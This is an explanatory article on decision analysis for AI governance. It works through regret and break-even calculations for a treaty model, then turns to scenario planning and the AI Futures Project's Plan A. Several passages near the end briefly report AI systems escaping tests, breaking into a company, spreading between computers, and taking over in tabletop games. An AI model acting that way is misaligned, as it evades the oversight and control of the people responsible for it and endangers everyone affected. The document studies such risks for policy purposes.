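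The box "hard and no treaty" also combines the difficulty of alignment, which nobody can choose, with the absence of a treaty, which governments can change. To test policies, the analyst should search the worlds under each policy separately. With no treaty in any world, alignment is hard in 2,000 of the 2,200 worlds that end in extinction. With a treaty in every world, it is hard in 1,000 of the 1,100 that do. Since hard alignment accounts for about 91% of the failures in both cases, a revised policy should add something that helps when alignment is hard, such as more safety research.

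This result is unsurprising, because the model's assumptions already made hard alignment dangerous. The search is more useful with dozens of parameters, where it can find combinations that the model's builders didn't expect. With that many parameters it can also find chance patterns, so the analyst should hold back some of the worlds and test the box on them.

### Regret and the break-even probability

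To compare the options, the analyst needs to put their benefits and drawbacks on one scale. Suppose each percentage point of extinction risk counts as one unit of loss, and a treaty's drawbacks, such as delayed medical advances, together count as five. A government using this scale would accept up to five extra percentage points of extinction risk to avoid those drawbacks.

If alignment is hard, the extinction risk is 20% with a treaty and 40% without one. If alignment is easy, the risks are 2% and 4%, respectively. Adding the cost of the treaty gives the losses in the table.

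| Choice | Loss if alignment is hard | Loss if alignment is easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 25 | 7 | 3 |
| No treaty | 40 | 4 | 15 |

Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the smallest loss available in the same circumstances. A government that signs a treaty has no regret if alignment is hard, but loses 7 units instead of 4 if alignment is easy, a regret of 3. A government that doesn't sign has a regret of 15 if alignment is hard (40 − 25) and none if it is easy. Under minimax regret, a government chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is signing the treaty.

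This rule ignores probabilities. To include them, let p be the probability that alignment is hard. The expected losses are:

Treaty: 25p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 18p

No treaty: 40p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 36p

The treaty has the lower expected loss if 7 + 18p is less than 4 + 36p, that is, if p is greater than 1/6.

The advisers only need to agree on whether the probability that alignment is hard is above or below the break-even point of 17%. An adviser who puts it at 20% and one who puts it at 90% should both support the treaty, while one who puts it at 10% should oppose it.

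### How the threshold moves

If the treaty costs c units, the break-even probability is (c − 2) ÷ 18.

| Cost of the treaty | The treaty wins if the chance of hard alignment is above |
|---|---|
| 2 units | 0% |
| 5 units | 17% |
| 8 units | 33% |
| 11 units | 50% |
| 14 units | 67% |
| 20 units | never |

At a cost of 11 units, the advisers with estimates of 20% and 90% no longer agree. Lowering the cost of a treaty, for example by developing inspections that don't interrupt a data centre's ordinary work, can therefore help people agree on a policy without changing their views on alignment.

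The break-even probability also depends on how well the treaty works. If the treaty reduced every extinction risk by a quarter instead of a half, it would save 10 units when alignment is hard and 1 unit when alignment is easy. At a cost of 5 units, the break-even probability would rise from 17% to 44%.

So far the calculation has ignored bad outcomes that people survive. In the treaty model, these occur in 30% of hard worlds with or without a treaty, but a treaty reduces them from 36% to 18% of easy worlds. If people consider such an outcome at least one sixth as serious as extinction, this reduction is worth at least 3 units, enough to make up for the treaty's disadvantage when alignment is easy. The treaty is then at least as good as the alternative whatever the probability of hard alignment. Two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about the treaty if one of them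 counts only extinction.

### Waiting for a warning

A government can also prepare a treaty now and sign it only if a warning appears. Suppose preparation costs 1 unit, and the warning appears in 80% of hard worlds and 10% of easy ones. The expected losses are:

Hard: 1 + 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 40 = 29

Easy: 1 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.3

Waiting is the best of the three options if the probability of hard alignment is between about 11% and 30%. Below that range the preparation isn't worthwhile, and above it the government should sign at once. Waiting is most attractive near the break-even point because the government gains most there from learning whether alignment is hard.

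This assumes that a late treaty works as well as an early one. If it came too late to reduce the risk in hard worlds, the loss there would be 45 units, worse than never signing. An analyst who recommends waiting should therefore estimate how much time would remain after the warning.

### Expected value or robustness?

Supporters of expected value, who weight each outcome by its probability, argue that people who refuse to name probabilities are still in effect choosing them, without having to defend the choice. The treaty model supports this argument. The largest regret is c − 2 units with a treaty and 20 − c without one, so minimax regret favours the treaty whenever it costs less than 11 units. Someone who assigned a 50% probability to hard alignment would make the same choice whatever the treaty cost. A rule that minimises the worst possible loss would accept a treaty costing up to 20 units,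 as would someone certain that alignment is hard.

These rules also don't account for evidence about how likely each scenario is. If research showed that alignment had only a 1% chance of being hard, the expected loss would be 7.2 units with a treaty and 4.4 without one, but minimax regret would still select the treaty.

Adding an option that nobody chooses can change which policy minimax regret favours. Suppose a proposed crash programme to speed up AI would lose 60 units if alignment is hard and gain 10 if it is easy. The possible gain raises the treaty's largest regret to 17 units (7 + 10), while the largest regret without a treaty stays at 15. Minimax regret now favours having no treaty, even though the crash programme is itself rejected because its largest regret is 35.

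Supporters of robustness reply that planners lack this probability. A policy optimized for an invented distribution may work only if that distribution is right. In an August 2026 podcast for Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, Kokotajlo described how Japanese commanders rehearsed the Battle of Midway. In one war game, the officer playing the Americans waited to the north and devastated the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed this result because they assumed the Americans didn't know the Japanese were coming, but in the real battle the Americans did know. Robust decision making is meant to keep planners from discarding such scenarios.

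Searching for failures can also lead to better options, as it did with the water plan, and lets people with different beliefs work on the same plan. Someone calculating expected values could also redesign the policy and test other probabilities, but an analysis that presents one best answer gives people less reason to.

The two approaches are compatible if the analyst searches for failures first and then calculates a break-even probability. When every defensible estimate is on the same side of that probability, the choice is easy. When estimates fall on both sides, somebody has to make a judgement under any decision rule, as supporters of expected value argue.

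### Scenario planning for AI risk

Corin Katzke argued for using related methods on AI in a post for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI risk. He argued that neither AI experts nor forecasters have a reliable record on AI, so people who work on AI governance should test strategies across several plausible futures. He sees this as a complement to forecasting. If a strategy works in some futures but not in others, it is worth forecasting which group is more likely. The break-even probability is a numerical version of this idea.

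Katzke's examples show why the parameters should vary together. One grid combines three assumptions about when artificial general intelligence arrives (no specified date, in about 20 years, or in about 5 years) with three levels of difficulty for technical safety.

The first column represents business as usual, with no date attached. The best date for advanced AI to arrive may depend on how easy safety is. A later date looks better on its own, as does easier safety, but if safety turns out to be easy, people might prefer advanced AI to arrive sooner so that they get its benefits earlier. The treaty model is similar, because the treaty's drawbacks outweigh its effect on extinction when alignment is easy.

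People can work through such a grid by hand, but Katzke puts the usual limit at four to six parameters. He cites Hua and Belfield's study of how well European competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. Their parameters gave 486 combinations, so they assessed the law against most parameters one at a time, which misses how the parameters interact. A computer can evaluate all 486, but only if somebody can write down how the law performs in each.

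Katzke also points out that a fixed condition for one party can be a choice for another. The American government can offer a treaty, for instance, but it can't choose whether China signs. An analyst advising one government should therefore treat the offer as the policy and the other side's answer as uncertain. With a 50% chance of hard alignment, the expected loss is 16 units with a treaty and 22 without one. If attempting to negotiate adds 0.6 units of loss whether or not it succeeds, the attempt lowers the expected loss when the chance of success is above 10% (0.6 ÷ (22 − 16)).

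He recommends judging strategies both by the catastrophes they prevent and by the successes they make possible, which he calls "theories of victory". Such a success should last, because a constant 1% annual risk of existential catastrophe adds up to about 63% over a century. If the risk instead started at 1% and shrank by a tenth every year, the total would never exceed about 10%. A policy can therefore look successful in an ensemble that ends in 2050 and still lead to catastrophe later.

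### The five plans in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, applies some of these ideas in a detailed story about Plan A, the plan the team recommends. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the central proposal is a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China.

In the story, AI companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030, but the two countries make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. The companies have to publish their research, which makes cheating easier to detect and helps companies in other countries catch up. The story compares Plan A with four alternatives, listed below from fastest to slowest.

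| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can | no |
| C | Slows down by a few months but tries to stay ahead | no |
| B | Slows down slightly and also obstructs Chinese AI, for example by sabotage | no |
| A | Slows down for about a decade, with inspections and open research | yes |
| S | Shuts AI development down | yes |

Kokotajlo explained the choice between the last two in a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He prefers Plan A mainly because he expects a shutdown to collapse eventually and the race to resume. If he became convinced that shutdown deals could last for decades, he might switch to something like Plan S.

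This is a break-even argument without the numbers. Suppose a shutdown leaves a 5% risk of catastrophe if it lasts and a 50% risk if it collapses, while Plan A has a 15% risk. The shutdown is then better if its chance of lasting is above about 78% (35 ÷ 45). The 5% and 50% are invented, but the calculation shows which quantities the two sides would need to argue about.

A slowdown can also last too long. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, gives several reasons. Agreements break down, and he notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The team estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using them could become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Better technology would gradually make dangerous AI possible on small, easily hidden computers. Other dangers,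 such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, also continue while people wait for AI that could help prevent them. An ensemble could treat the length of the delay as a policy choice and look for the point where these risks outweigh the benefit of more time for alignment research.

### How Plan A was tested

The AI Futures Project tests a proposal by writing a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal succeeds, a method it calls "scenario scrutiny". Writing the story often reveals problems that are easy to miss in a summary. For example, companies would keep building chips during an agreed slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power. Tom Davidson compares these chips to dry tinder. In the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make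 it about ten times as fast.

Plan A therefore requires that either country can destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. The centres could have remote off switches, or each country could build its centres where the other could easily seize them, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. Adding this requirement resembles the fourth step of robust decision making, in which the analyst finds a failure and adds a measure against it.

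Kokotajlo has since told 80,000 Hours that the story should have shown the United States regulating its own companies before approaching China, partly because there may be less time than the story assumes. He thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and if it is, a deal made in 2029 could come too late.

Scenario scrutiny still doesn't test every policy in the same worlds. The team wrote short stories for the other plans, but in those for Plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China verify its compliance. In the main story, the American government makes wise choices by assumption and China accepts the deal. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the plans with those of better diplomacy. A fuller test would run all five plans with easy and hard alignment, early and late automation, and a China that accepts,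 refuses or cheats. The team has written a branch in which Plan A fails because regulators approve a dangerous AI. Kokotajlo considers this the plan's most likely failure.

### Where the probabilities come from

The team puts the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. In its announcement, the team still calls Plan A the ["least bad plan"](#) it knows of.

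 AI Futures Project members present the plan as a recommendation, so a low chance of adoption isn't an objection to it.

These numbers are personal judgements. The team has run about 100 tabletop exercises, but only about ten assumed at the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo recalls that those games went much better on average. He also remembers roughly two in which a cruder version of the plan failed and misaligned AI took over, and probably one in which the American president became a dictator.

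Three failures in about ten games would be 30%, twice his estimate, but the difference means little with so few games. If the true risk were 15%, there would still be a 20% chance of no catastrophe in ten games (0.85^10). In some games, the person playing the AI systems also decided whether those systems were aligned. The share of games that ended well therefore partly reflects what those players believed about alignment, and more games with the same players wouldn't correct that.

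The exercises are better at showing how a plan can go wrong. In three or four of the 100 or so games, the players independently reached the same unresolved situation. Most data centres had shut down under an international agreement, one or both governments were running a secret project on smuggled chips, and an escaped AI was moving between small groups of computers. Leaders in many games also tried to stop AI development after an alarming incident, but they usually acted too late, which is a reason to doubt a policy of waiting for a warning.

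The estimates also change in response to news. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Lawfare's host, Kevin Frazier, the team then raised its probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered its probability for Plan D from 30% to 20%. The three-point increase for Plan A is much smaller than the team's range of 5–20%, so readers shouldn't give it much weight.

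Combining the two estimates requires a third, the risk if Plan A doesn't happen. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions. If the risk of catastrophe without Plan A were 50%, raising the chance of Plan A by ten percentage points would lower the total risk by 3.5 points (0.1 × (50 − 15)). That calculation holds only if the plan causes the whole difference in risk. Countries able to agree on Plan A might also handle other dangers better, and part of the difference would then come from their good relations.

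### How to report the results to policymakers

Policymakers often see only one sentence or one chart from an analysis, so the most important qualifications have to be in it.

The analyst should state the pinned assumptions next to the result, because "a 15% chance of catastrophe" means little without "if the United States and China carry out Plan A". The analyst should also say whether the ensemble set the assumption in every run or kept only the runs where it happened to hold, because only the first method estimates what a policy would do.

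A report should show every end state and define each one on the same page. In the treaty model, having a treaty in every world halves the risk of extinction, but almost a quarter of those worlds still suffer a lasting, severe loss. A report that mentions only the lower extinction risk leaves this out. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a web page that collects published estimates, uses different shapes on its chart to mark differences in definition, period and conditions.

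An analyst should report a range for each policy and for the difference between them. If the chance that alignment is hard is between 25% and 75%, the extinction risk is between 6.5% and 15.5% with a treaty and between 13% and 31% without one. The treaty halves the risk at every point in the range, a reduction of between 6.5 and 15.5 percentage points, but a reader who saw only the two overlapping ranges might conclude that it could make things worse. The analyst should also say that these ranges cover uncertainty about one parameter and not about the structure of the model.

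Reporting likelihood separately from consequence lets policymakers replace whichever estimate they disagree with, such as the chance that alignment is hard or the risk of extinction if it is hard.

A summary of the treaty model that follows these rules could read: "We invented these figures and assumed that a treaty halves the risk of extinction. If alignment is hard, that risk is 20% with a treaty and 40% without one, and other lasting, severe losses occur in 30% of cases either way. If alignment is easy, the extinction risk is 2% with a treaty and 4% without one, and other lasting, severe losses occur in 18% of cases with a treaty and 36% without one. Our advisers put the chance that alignment is hard between 25% and 75%. If we count only the treaty's effect on extinction risk, and judge its drawbacks to be as bad as five percentage points of that risk, the treaty is the better choice when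 the chance that alignment is hard is above one in six."
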